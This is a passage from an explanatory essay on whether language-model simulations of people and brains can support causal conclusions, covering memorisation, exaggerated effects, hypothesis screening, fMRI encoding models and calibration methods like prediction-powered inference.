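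Hullman and colleagues say that researchers rarely check for this. Of 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues had reviewed, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared the model with human forecasters on new experiments. GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of experiments that weren't public when its training data ended, so it can't have been repeating those results. It may still have relied on similar experiments, since a new study often tests a familiar idea with new wording.

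Another way to check for memorisation is to change a famous test so that the right answer changes too. In one standard test, a person sees a closed container with a misleading label, and the test-taker must say what that person thinks is inside. Lin cites Ullman's finding that models can fail when the container is transparent and the person can see the contents.

Bias in published research may also help explain the false positives that Cui and colleagues found. Journals have long preferred studies that find an effect, so the literature a model is trained on probably contains far more reports of effects than of null results.

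### People who are too alike

Simulated participants also tend to vary too little. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Language models' answers were almost always 19 or 20. People chose a much wider range of numbers, with a median of 17.

Low variation in simulated answers can exaggerate an effect even if the averages are right, because psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a message raises average agreement by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If real people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift is 0.6 standard deviations, three times as large.

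Adding personas doesn't necessarily produce the right kind of variation. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. The study looked at opinion surveys, but an experimenter who asks whether a message works better on one group than another could easily have the same problem.

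A model may be wrong about some groups' opinions but about other groups' responses to treatment. Pew's companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reports that digital twins were especially inaccurate about Republicans and Black adults. Yet Bickley says that GPT-4 predicted treatment effects somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The two studies differ in many ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits what Li and Ji found across countries.

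Running the simulation again doesn't reveal any of these errors. Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with 21 simulated datasets. According to the summary in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the simulations could reproduce their own results well without matching real people's answers equally well.

### The case for simulated participants

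Anthis and colleagues accept most of these criticisms. They list five problems: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers that come from non-human processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They think researchers can make progress on all five, and that most studies so far have used only a few of the available methods.

One of those methods is to give the model much more information about each person. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and put each transcript into a prompt. The model then predicted a participant's survey answers 85% as well as the participant's own answers from two weeks earlier did, and its accuracy varied less between demographic groups. Researchers can also ask the model for an expert's forecast instead of a role-played answer, or train it further on human data, which worked well for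 Gui and Toubia.

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots". Anthis and colleagues reply that theoretical arguments can settle only part of the dispute, and that researchers should test the simulations. For now, they recommend using simulations only for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false positive does less harm than it would in a final result. Simulated answers could replace human ones altogether only under much stricter conditions.

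That is a reasonable position, and the rapid improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports it. Nearly all the error rates above come from models that the leading companies have since replaced, so they may overstate the errors of current models. Greater capability should improve predictions, but it can't determine which of two questions an ambiguous prompt is meant to pose, or turn a sentence about agreement into social pressure.

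### Whether text contains causal knowledge

Defenders of language models also argue that the text these models learn from isn't purely observational. It includes many reports of experiments, such as a trial in which patients lived longer after researchers assigned them a drug at random. It also includes descriptions of everyday interventions, such as moving a plant to the window and watching it recover. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data alone almost never settle what an intervention would do. But a model trained on text that also reports the results of interventions could predict the effect of an intervention correctly without contradicting the theorem.

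The usual objection is that language models are "causal parrots", a name Matej Zečević and colleagues gave them in 2023. A model can repeat causal statements that people have written down without being able to work out a causal relationship that nobody has stated. On this view, even if the repeated statements are true, repeating them is no reason to trust the model about a new experiment.

GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments suggests that it can do more than repeat individual results. But members of the public did nearly as well, presumably without having read the research, so both may have relied on common experience of how people react to messages. Neither result shows how well a model would predict the effect of an intervention unlike any that people have described.

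A model's answers may not reflect what it has learned from an experiment. Gui and Toubia also trained GPT-4o mini on a mixture of their pricing survey and records of Amazon shoppers' purchases, which left out decisions not to buy. With the usual prompt, the average error was 0.233, compared with 0.134 when they had trained it on the survey alone. With the prompt that described the experiment, the same model's error fell to 0.126. The model had evidently kept what it learned from the survey, but how much of it appeared in the answers depended on the wording of the prompt.

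## Using the model to propose hypotheses and the world to test them

Critics and defenders of in-silico experiments mostly agree that a researcher can use them to pick the most promising hypothesis, then test it by intervening on the target. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". If the model is wrong, the researcher wastes an experiment but doesn't report a false finding about people, because her conclusion rests only on the test on the target.

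While she is exploring, she can try as many ideas as she likes. Suppose the researcher with the message about flooding has a language model simulate responses to 200 versions of it, and one version raises support for a carbon tax more than the rest. Before she recruits anyone, she should write down:

- the exact wording of the message, and what the comparison group will read
- whom she will recruit, and how many
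- how and when she will measure support for the tax
- how she will analyse the answers, and which results would count against the message

If she leaves these open, she could try several measures of support and report the one that agrees with the simulation.

The simulated effect is a poor guide to how many people she needs. Choosing the best of 200 versions favours those whose effects the model overestimates, and simulated effects are often two or three times too large anyway. Suppose she recruits enough people for an 80% chance of detecting the simulated effect at the usual 5% threshold. If the real effect is half that size, her chance of detecting it is only about 29%, and she might well give up on a message that works. She would need four times as many people to get back to 80%.

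### Simulated brain scans

Language neuroscience offers the fullest example of this approach because researchers can scan the same people again to test a model's predictions. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, in thousands of small cubes called voxels. To build an encoding model, researchers scan a person listening to stories and run the text of those stories through a language model. They then fit a formula that predicts each voxel's response from the language model's internal activity. The encoding model can then predict the response to any text without another scan.

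*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (Jain, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes four published experiments that researchers repeated in this way. The first compared concrete words with abstract ones. The simulation agreed with the original scans in some regions, such as the angular gyri, but not in others.

The second experiment was meant to find where the brain combines two words into one meaning. The original study compared phrases such as "red boat" with "cup boat" and "xkq boat", using 25 nouns, six colours and six non-words. The simulation used more than 147,000 phrases and measured how much each voxel's predicted response changed when a non-word replaced the first word. It identified the two regions that the original study had found, along with several others. Jain and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that any of these regions has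 a causal role in combining words.

In the third, people had listened to a story with its words, sentences or paragraphs in scrambled order. The scans suggested that auditory regions process information over short stretches and parietal and frontal regions over long ones. The simulation reproduced much of this pattern, but with more variation within regions and between people.

In the fourth simulation, auditory cortex forgot irrelevant earlier text faster than higher-level regions did, whereas Chien and Honey had found that all regions of the human brain forget it at about the same rate. The researchers traced the difference to the language model, which seemed unable to discard useless context. When they cut a story into chunks of fixed length and shuffled them, the model predicted the next words less well after an irrelevant chunk than after no context. They had a reason to look for this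 fault because the earlier human experiment had given a different result. If they had run only the simulation, they might have reported the difference in forgetting rates as a discovery about the brain.

Jain and colleagues call simulation a "complement to and not a substitute for" experiments on people and give several reasons for caution. If the training stories rarely mention politics, researchers may misjudge what a voxel that responds to politics does. A common way of processing the text can make slowly changing features, such as the topic, correlate with the rate of speech, so a region that responds only to the rate may seem to respond to the topic. A language model can also predict a region's activity without doing the same computation. They advise researchers to simulate a voxel only if the model predicts its responses to new stories better than chance, and to repeat the simulation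 with other models.

### From a formula to a story

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience*, took the step that Jain and colleagues recommend and went back to the scanner. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*. The method works as follows:

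1. Scan three people as each listens to about 20 hours of stories. Build two encoding models for each person, using different language models.
2. For a voxel that the encoding models predict well, find the phrases of one to three words that give the highest predicted responses.
3. Have GPT-4 summarise those phrases in a short explanation, such as "food preparation". Check that the encoding model also predicts a strong response to new phrases that fit the explanation.
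4. Keep voxels for which the two encoding models largely agree about which phrases produce strong responses. From these, choose 17 voxels per person with varied explanations.
5. Have GPT-4 write stories of 17 paragraphs, each paragraph built around one voxel's explanation.
6. Scan the same three people as they read the stories on a screen. Compare each voxel's average response to its own paragraphs with its average response to the others.

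The last step uses real brain activity, not predictions, so a bad encoding model can make the test fail but can't produce the response needed for it to succeed.

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraphs. The average increase over all 51 was about 0.2 standard deviations, small but statistically significant in each of the three people. Antonello and colleagues checked the stories and found that the paragraphs fit their explanations and that the encoding models predicted strong responses to them. The failures therefore most likely came from the encoding models, not from poorly written stories. A voxel's explanation tended to work better when its two models agreed more closely.

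Antonello and colleagues also applied the method to whole regions. In one participant, the stories raised activity in all eight regions they targeted. Three of these regions are known to respond to places, and a story written for any one of them activated all three. The researchers then searched for explanations that would separate the three. In that participant they succeeded for two, finding location names for one and, oddly, unappetising foods for the other. In a second participant they succeeded for all three. Microsoft Research's statement that the method "teased the three apart" is therefore fully true of only one of the two participants.

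The results varied even more when the researchers looked for previously unknown brain regions. They divided the prefrontal cortex of two participants into hundreds of small patches and kept those whose explanations were stable, 73 in one person and 128 in the other. In the scanner, 47 of the 73 patches (64%) responded significantly to text that fitted their explanation, but only 21 of the 128 (16%) did. Some of the successful patches responded to dialogue, clock times or measurements, and lay in similar places in both people.

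### What the scan establishes

Antonello and colleagues define the treatment as the explanation a paragraph was written to fit and the outcome as the average response in the scanner. For a successful voxel, the scan supports the claim that text written to fit "food preparation" raises activity at that spot in this person's brain, compared with the other paragraphs in the same stories. Running the encoding model alone could not have established this effect on a real brain.

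A region could respond to a paragraph even if the explanation is wrong, contrary to Microsoft Research's stronger claim that it lights up "only if the explanation is right". A paragraph about preparing food probably also mentions hands, tools and kitchens, and the voxel might be responding to one of those. This is a problem of construct validity, like the question of whether a sentence about agreement amounts to social pressure. One of the explanations was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues themselves think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

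They did test whether voxels still respond to their explanations in an unusual context, by writing paragraphs that combined two unrelated explanations. Both matching voxels generally responded. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on the surrounding topic, but the test can't separate the effect of food from the effects of things that nearly always appear with it.

The scan also doesn't show that a person needs the region to understand text about food. To test that, researchers would have to disrupt the region and see whether understanding got worse. Three people are also too few to show how common a pattern is. And a voxel may respond to more than one kind of text. When Antonello and colleagues tried two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one worked, and they warn that another encoding model might lead to a different, equally valid explanation.

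A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Antonello and colleagues looked for text that would activate one of five language regions more than the others and found none. They take this as strong support for the view that the regions do the same job, which it would be if the method reliably found such text wherever it exists. But the search can find only differences that the encoding models have captured, and these models had already failed for some voxels.

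### When screening helps

Exploring with a model saves work only if the model is more likely to flag a real effect than a nonexistent one. Hullman and colleagues point out that real effects are often rare among the candidates. For example, many experiments could test a theory that mindfulness helps students study, but only a few may show an effect.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate effects are real. A model flags 81% of the real effects and 83% of the others, the highest rates that Cui and colleagues found when they simulated published experiments. It flags 81 real effects and 747 false ones, so only 9.8% of the flagged effects are real, and the researcher would do just as well picking candidates at random. If the model flagged only 20% of the false effects, or 180, then 31% of the flagged effects would be real.

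Now suppose she tests every flagged effect on people, in experiments that detect 80% of real effects and give a false positive for 5% of the others:

| Screen | Effects tested on people | Real effects detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 45 |
| Flags 83% of false effects | 828 | 65 | 37 |
| Flags 20% of false effects | 261 | 65 | 9 |

The better screen cuts the number of experiments she runs by nearly three quarters. It also makes her findings more trustworthy, since 88% of her significant results are real, compared with 64% when she tests everything. The worse screen discards candidates more or less at random, so it loses real effects in the same proportion as it reduces experiments.

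These figures are made up, except for the 81% and the 83%, which may come from different models. The table also assumes that a stricter screen still catches 81% of the real effects, though in practice it would probably miss more. But the calculation shows why statistical significance, which is easy to reach with unlimited simulated answers, is a bad way to screen. It would be better to rank the candidates by the size of the simulated effect and choose the cut-off by trying the model on experiments with known results.

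### Automating the exploration

In *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024), a language model does nearly all the exploring. Given a situation such as "two people bargaining over a mug", the system has GPT-4 propose an outcome and some possible causes, play the people involved, and answer questions about what happened. It ran 405 conversations about the mug with different combinations of the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points.

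The system writes down a causal graph before it runs anything, and the graph determines the analysis, much as a preregistered plan would. Manning and colleagues show that without the graph, an analyst can adjust for the wrong variable. The buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both affected how long the conversation lasted. But when they reanalysed the data as if they didn't know the graph, and adjusted for whether a deal took place, both effects all but disappeared. That adjustment was wrong because the deal was itself a result of the budget and the price.

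They also asked GPT-4 to guess the results of four such experiments without running them. It got the direction right for 10 of the 12 causal paths, but its guesses about the size of the effects were on average 13.2 times too large. Hullman and colleagues cite the 10 out of 12 in a discussion of how well models predict human effects, but no people took part, and Manning and colleagues compared GPT-4's guesses with the behaviour of agents that GPT-4 also played. The result shows that running a simulation can yield information that asking the model doesn't.

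Manning and colleagues came closest to an outside check when they simulated an auction with three bidders. The prices stayed close to the second-highest budget, as auction theory predicts. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the agents behave like people. Any bidders who keep bidding until they reach their budgets will produce that price, because the bidding stops when the second-richest one drops out. The researchers acknowledge that a "fundamental jump" remains from simulations to human subjects.

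### Whether screening narrows research

Manning and colleagues also say that none of their findings was "counterintuitive". This points to a problem with screening. A later test on people catches effects that the model wrongly predicts, but not those it wrongly rules out, because nobody tests them. In the illustration, the screen loses 19 of the 100 real effects. These are unlikely to be a random 19, because a model trained on existing text or recordings will probably do worst on effects unlike anything in them, which may be the ones most worth finding.

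Biologists have similarly argued about model organisms, the few species that laboratories study to learn about others, such as fruit flies and mice. Critics say that focusing on these species has led researchers to neglect most others. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reports mixed evidence. In the journal *Genetics*, the share of papers on non-model species has fallen sharply since 1960. But an analysis of 817,239 publications found that the share using model organisms fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. So a popular tool doesn't always displace the alternatives, though it may do so within a field.

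Defenders of screening can reply that researchers' own expectations narrow the search too. A researcher designing an experiment by hand would probably not have tried unappetising foods on a region known for responding to places. The simulation of two-word phrases covered hundreds of times as many phrases as researchers could have tested on people. This reply is fair when the model has learned from recordings of the target, as encoding models have, but less convincing for simulated participants, whose answers come largely from what people have already written.

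A researcher could guard against the problem by also testing a random sample of the candidates the model rejected. This would be expensive. The better screen in the illustration rejects 739 candidates, of which 19 are real effects, so 50 extra experiments would include only about one real effect on average. Testing candidates on which different models disagree might be a better use of the money.

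### Language models as model organisms

Some researchers want to study language models the way biologists study mice. Trott, in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, points out that no animal can fill this role for language. Neuroscientists can learn how vision works by recording from single neurons in a rat's visual system or disabling them, but rats have nothing we can recognise as language. In a language model, researchers can inspect or disable any unit.

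Trott thinks language models suit two kinds of question. One is how much of human linguistic behaviour a system could learn from text alone. If a model trained only on text does as well as people on some task, text is enough to learn that task, although people may learn it another way. The other is how a system gets from words to an answer, for instance at what stage it distinguishes a river bank from a financial one. Trott accepts that the models differ from people in important ways, such as learning from far more words than any child hears. But psychologists already base many of their conclusions on Western undergraduates, who are also unrepresentative of people in general.

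The neuroscientist Mariya Toneva makes a related case in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Language models can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. This is puzzling because the models are trained only on text. Toneva's group suspected that the models were using the length of written words, since longer words usually have more sounds. When the group removed word-length information from a model, it could no longer predict that activity.

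In this case, intervening on the model prevented a false conclusion about the brain by showing that the prediction worked because spelling correlates with sound. Toneva warns that her group caught the error only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. The group now also trains language models further on brain recordings to make them resemble the brain more closely, and hopes to find new hypotheses by examining what the models have learned.

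Biologists extrapolate from mice to people partly because the two share ancestors, and so share many mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neural networks lack this shared history, so it is unclear what they can stand in for. It cites Hardalupas, who thinks neural networks are more like Krogh organisms, which scientists choose because one unusual feature makes a particular problem easy to study. The squid is the standard example, since one of its nerve fibres is so large that researchers could control the voltage across its membrane.

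Hardalupas's comparison seems the better one. A language model is convenient for studying certain questions because researchers can inspect its internals, but that gives no general reason to expect people to work the same way. A researcher who finds a mechanism in a model therefore has a hypothesis about people, and has to look for the mechanism in people separately.

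## Combining simulated and real observations in one causal estimate

A researcher who uses a model only to choose hypotheses discards its predictions once she has data from people. Since the predictions are so easy to produce, she might prefer to count them as data, either in place of people's answers or alongside them.

### Using predictions in place of data

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out two conditions for substituting a language model's output for a real measurement:

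- **No training leakage.** The model's training data must not overlap with the cases used to test it. Otherwise its accuracy on those cases will overstate its accuracy on new ones.
- **Harmless errors.** Replacing the real measurements with the model's must leave the quantity that the researcher is estimating unchanged.

Leakage is hard to rule out. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Since very few bills pass, always answering "no" would have done slightly better. When they gave it only the first half of each description, it completed 344 of them word for word, so those descriptions were almost certainly in its training data. Telling it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction only reduced the number to 330.

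A surer remedy is to test a model on documents written after its developers published its weights. Another is to draw the test cases at random from a complete collection. Some of them may be in the model's training data, but on average the same share of the rest of the collection will be too.

The condition on errors is harder to meet, because even an accurate model can fail it. Opposite errors in the two groups add up in the estimated effect, as they did with the simulated ratings of support for a carbon tax. Suppose the researcher with the message about flooding has a model predict who supports the tax, and the model is right about 90% of people in each group. Among people who have read the message, it wrongly classifies 7.5% as supporters and 2.5% as opponents, and among the others these percentages are reversed. The model overstates support by 0.05 among those who read the message and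 understates it by 0.05 among those who didn't, so a true effect of 0.03 would appear as 0.13.

Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model isn't always a safe substitute for real measurements even when all its errors are known to be small, because small errors can still vary with the treatment. To be safe in every analysis, the model would have to reproduce the real measurements exactly in every case.

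Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression that treated a model's labels as correct when 90% of them were. The bias was about 30%, according to Hullman and colleagues, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. With more labels from the same model, the intervals would shrink around the wrong value and contain the true value even less often.

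Without real measurements, the researcher can't tell whether she has this problem. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts for each model. They then related the labels to the company's share returns. The size of the estimated relationship, and even its direction, depended on the model and the prompt.

### Measuring the error in a real sample

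Hullman and colleagues describe two responses to this problem. The first, which they call heuristic validation, is common. Researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in one setting, often after improving the prompt or the model, and then rely on simulations in a related setting. This can be useful for exploration, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors in the new setting are unrelated to the treatment.

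The alternative is statistical calibration, in which the researcher measures the model's errors within the study itself. She collects real answers from some people, and has the model predict the answers of those same people and of many others. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For an average, the estimate is

θ̂ = Ȳ − λ(f̄ₙ − f̄ₘ).

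Ȳ is the average real answer of the *n* people in the sample, f̄ₙ is the average prediction for those people, and f̄ₘ is the average prediction for the *N* others. The weight λ determines how much the predictions affect the estimate.

Suppose 100 people have read the message and half of them support the tax, so Ȳ = 0.50. The model's average prediction is 0.62 for these people and 0.60 for 10,000 others from the same population. At full weight, λ = 1, the corrected estimate is

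0.50 − (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.48.

The model overstates support by 0.12 in the sample, but the same error should affect both averages of its predictions and cancel out. The difference between the averages then suggests that these 100 people are slightly more favourable to the tax than the population they came from. If λ = 0, the researcher ignores the predictions and reports 0.50.

In the simplest case, Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, starts with the predictions for everybody else, 0.60, and subtracts the error measured in the sample, 0.12, which again gives 0.48. The researcher needn't sample everyone with equal probability, but she must know each case's probability of selection, and none can be zero.

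A third method fits a model of the error, so the correction can differ between, say, young and old people. Its accuracy depends on whether the researcher has modelled the error correctly.

### Correcting each arm of an experiment

To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher makes the same correction in each arm and subtracts the control result from the treatment result. Suppose another 100 people didn't read the message, and 44% of them support the tax. The model's average prediction is 0.41 for them and 0.40 for the 10,000 others without the message.

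| | People's answers | Predictions for them | Predictions for others | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| No message | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The model alone gives an effect of 0.20. The corrected estimate is 0.05, close to the 0.06 from people alone, even though the model's errors differ between the arms. With only 100 people per arm, neither the corrected estimate nor the people-only estimate is distinguishable from zero, since a 95% interval around the 0.06 extends about 0.14 either way.

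The corrected estimate is causal only because the real people were randomly assigned to read the message or not. If they had chosen for themselves, the correction would have removed the model's errors but not the confounding. At the hospital where doctors mostly treated the severely ill, for example, calibrating a model against the raw death rates would only make the estimate of +0.15 more precise, although the treatment's true effect was −0.075.

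Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, argue that experimenters don't need a new method to combine simulated and real observations. They can put the prediction for each participant into an ordinary regression, as they already do with age or earlier answers. The regression compares the average prediction in each arm with the average for all participants, so experimenters don't need to simulate 10,000 other people. Random assignment ensures that any gap between the two averages is due to chance.

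Researchers can also use a digital twin to fill in the potential outcome that nobody observes. The model predicts how each person who read the message would have answered without it, and how each person who didn't read it would have answered with it. Arbour and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate is biased unless the predictions are right on average. When the two arms are the same size, the method averages the estimate from real answers with the model's estimate. If the model predicts an effect of 0.20 for these participants and their real answers give an estimate of 0.06, the combined estimate is 0.13.

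### How much precision the predictions add

For an average, the gain depends on the correlation *r* between people's answers and the predictions for them. Write σ for the standard deviation of the answers and *s* for that of the predictions. If the others are a separate sample from the same population, the variance of the corrected estimate is

σ²/*n* − 2λ*r*σ*s*/*n* + λ²*s*²(1/*n* + 1/*N*).

The first term is the variance without any predictions. The second is what the predictions save, and the third is the noise they bring in. The variance is lowest when

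λ = *r*(σ/*s*) × *N*/(*N* + *n*).

Putting this value back into the formula gives

(σ²/*n*)(1 − *r*²*N*/(*N* + *n*)).

The estimate is therefore as precise as one from

*n* / (1 − *r*²*N*/(*N* + *n*))

people with no predictions. This number is the effective sample size. For 100 people and 10,000 predictions for others, it comes to:

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample, best weight | Effective sample, full weight |
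|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 99 |
| 0.7 | 194 | 164 |
| 0.9 | 505 | 476 |

The last column assumes that the predictions vary as much as the answers do. With a correlation of 0.3, giving the predictions full weight loses as much precision as dropping 29 people from the sample. The best weight would be about 0.3, which would change the estimate from 0.50 to 0.494 instead of 0.48. Newer versions of prediction-powered inference choose the weight from the data for this reason. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that a fixed weight of 1 can do worse than ignoring the predictions, but the best possible weight never does.

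Generating more predictions soon stops helping. As *N* grows, the effective sample size approaches *n*/(1 − *r*²), so at a correlation of 0.3 even a billion predictions would help only about as much as adding ten people for every hundred in the sample.

How much a model improves precision in an experiment depends on how well its predictions correlate with real outcomes within each arm. A model that predicted who favours carbon taxes might add a good deal of precision, even if it couldn't predict the message's effect at all. If it predicted that effect exactly but gave everyone in an arm the same prediction, it would add none. The reported correlations between simulated and real treatment effects, such as GPT-4's 0.85 across many experiments, are therefore a poor guide to how much a model would help in any one of them.

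Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed planning experiments around such a combination, with people as the gold standard and predictions as "potentially informative observations". They combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. For a simple average, that gain would need a correlation of about 0.35:

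10,000 / (1 − 0.35² × 100,000/110,000) ≈ 11,250.

Broska and colleagues were estimating causal effects, so the relevant correlation is between each person's real answer's contribution to the estimate and the contribution the prediction would make in its place. But 0.35 still gives a rough idea of how well the model predicted people's answers.

### Assumptions, and how they fail

The correction doesn't require the model to be accurate or unbiased, but it does require several other things.

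The real sample and the others must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to reweight one to match the other. Suppose the 100 people are students, the 10,000 others represent the whole country, and the model overstates support by 0.12 among students but is right on average about the country. Subtracting 0.12 from the correct national estimate of 0.60 then gives 0.48, which is too low. Some newer methods combine reweighting with a model of the outcome, and remain valid if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

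The real sample must also be large enough to estimate the error. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average error in a sample of 100 has a standard error of 0.05. The measured overstatement of 0.12 is then compatible with a true overstatement of anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.22. The confidence interval should reflect this uncertainty, but the usual formulas are reliable only in reasonably large samples. An unbiased method is right on average over many samples, but no method guarantees a correct estimate from any single sample, which Hullman and colleagues say researchers often overlook.

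Finally, nobody may have trained the model on the answers used to correct it. Suppose the researcher trains it on her 100 people until it reproduces their answers, so that its average prediction for them is exactly 0.50, while its average for the others remains 0.60. The corrected estimate at full weight is

0.50 − (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.60.

The model's error has passed uncorrected into the result. Choosing the weight from the data would make this harder to notice, because the near-perfect correlation in the sample would lead her to give the predictions almost full weight. She can avoid the problem by training on one group of people and correcting with another. The same caution applies to choosing a prompt because it fits the sample well. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends splitting the sample even when choosing the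 weight.

This requirement is weaker than Ludwig and colleagues' condition on leakage. Training on reports of similar experiments may improve a model's predictions, which does no harm as long as the model has no special information about the people in the real sample.

No correction can help when the real measurement is wrong. If people say they support the tax to please the interviewer, the corrected estimate will measure more precisely what people say to interviewers. If nobody has answered the question, there are no real answers to correct with. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) addresses that case by carrying over patterns from other questions that people have answered, so its results depend on whether the same patterns hold for the new question.

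### Whether the gain is worth the trouble

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the model's error would be just as satisfied using only those answers. Broska and colleagues increased their effective sample size by about 13%, which would narrow a confidence interval by only about 6%. Hullman and colleagues also cite Krsteski and colleagues, who used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%.

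Whether predictions are worth buying depends partly on the size of the study. In their planning example, Van Loon and Kanopka assume that a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 predictions cost $100 and replace about ten people, who would have cost $50. Buying only 1,000 predictions gives nearly the same gain for $10, but few researchers would learn a new method to save $35. In a study the size of Broska and colleagues', about $1,100 of predictions would replace $6,375 worth of extra responses.

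Adjusting for ordinary information about participants can reduce variance more than adding a language model does. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which this adjustment cut the variance by a median of roughly 25%, equivalent to having a third more people. In 50 medical trials, the median cut was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. Broska and colleagues' gain from adding a language model corresponds to a cut of about 11%. A language model is worth adding only if its predictions contain information about the participants that these records don't.

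Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested this on two field trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They used GPT-4o and four models with downloadable weights. They also trained copies of those four on related studies, on a pilot sample from the trial, or on both. They did not use the pilot participants' outcomes in the correction.

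In these trials, the predictions alone could have misled researchers. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the people whom Batistoni and colleagues had set aside for testing. The four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training on the pilot brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced chance variation in the pilot. The payment had appeared to raise vaccination by 1.6 points in the pilot, and models trained only on the pilot predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across all the treatments in both trials, these models' errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than the errors from predicting that no treatment had any effect.

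Combining the predictions with real outcomes improved precision only in Sweden, where the gain was equivalent to adding up to 15% more participants, or about 250 in a sample of 1,657. But the Swedish questionnaire included four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and a simple logistic regression on the answers came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain in every arm. In Ghana, vaccination depended heavily on the village, and the demographic details in the prompts didn't show which villages had high rates.

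The latest results on human behaviour don't show much larger gains than the earlier ones. Arbour and colleagues tried their method on a large set of survey experiments, an email marketing test and an experiment on a technology platform, and describe the gains as "real if modest". They found greater benefits in studies with a lot of text or other unstructured data, which a language model can process but a standard regression can't.

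Newer models may predict people's answers better than the models in these studies, several of which are already old, but people's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose the correlation between people's answers to a question on two occasions is 0.5, and the changes between occasions are random. Then no model can predict their answers with a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71, and the effective sample size can at most double, however many predictions the researcher uses.

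Labelling text offers more room for improvement, because trained readers agree with one another more than a person agrees with herself from one survey to the next. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew 5,000 congressional bills, had language models label their topics, and corrected the results using expert labels for 250 of the bills. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased and, on average, closer to the truth than estimates from the 250 expert labels alone, whichever model and prompt the team used. If the researcher with the message about flooding asked her participants to write their views, a model would probably help her more by rating what they wrote than by guessing what other people would say.
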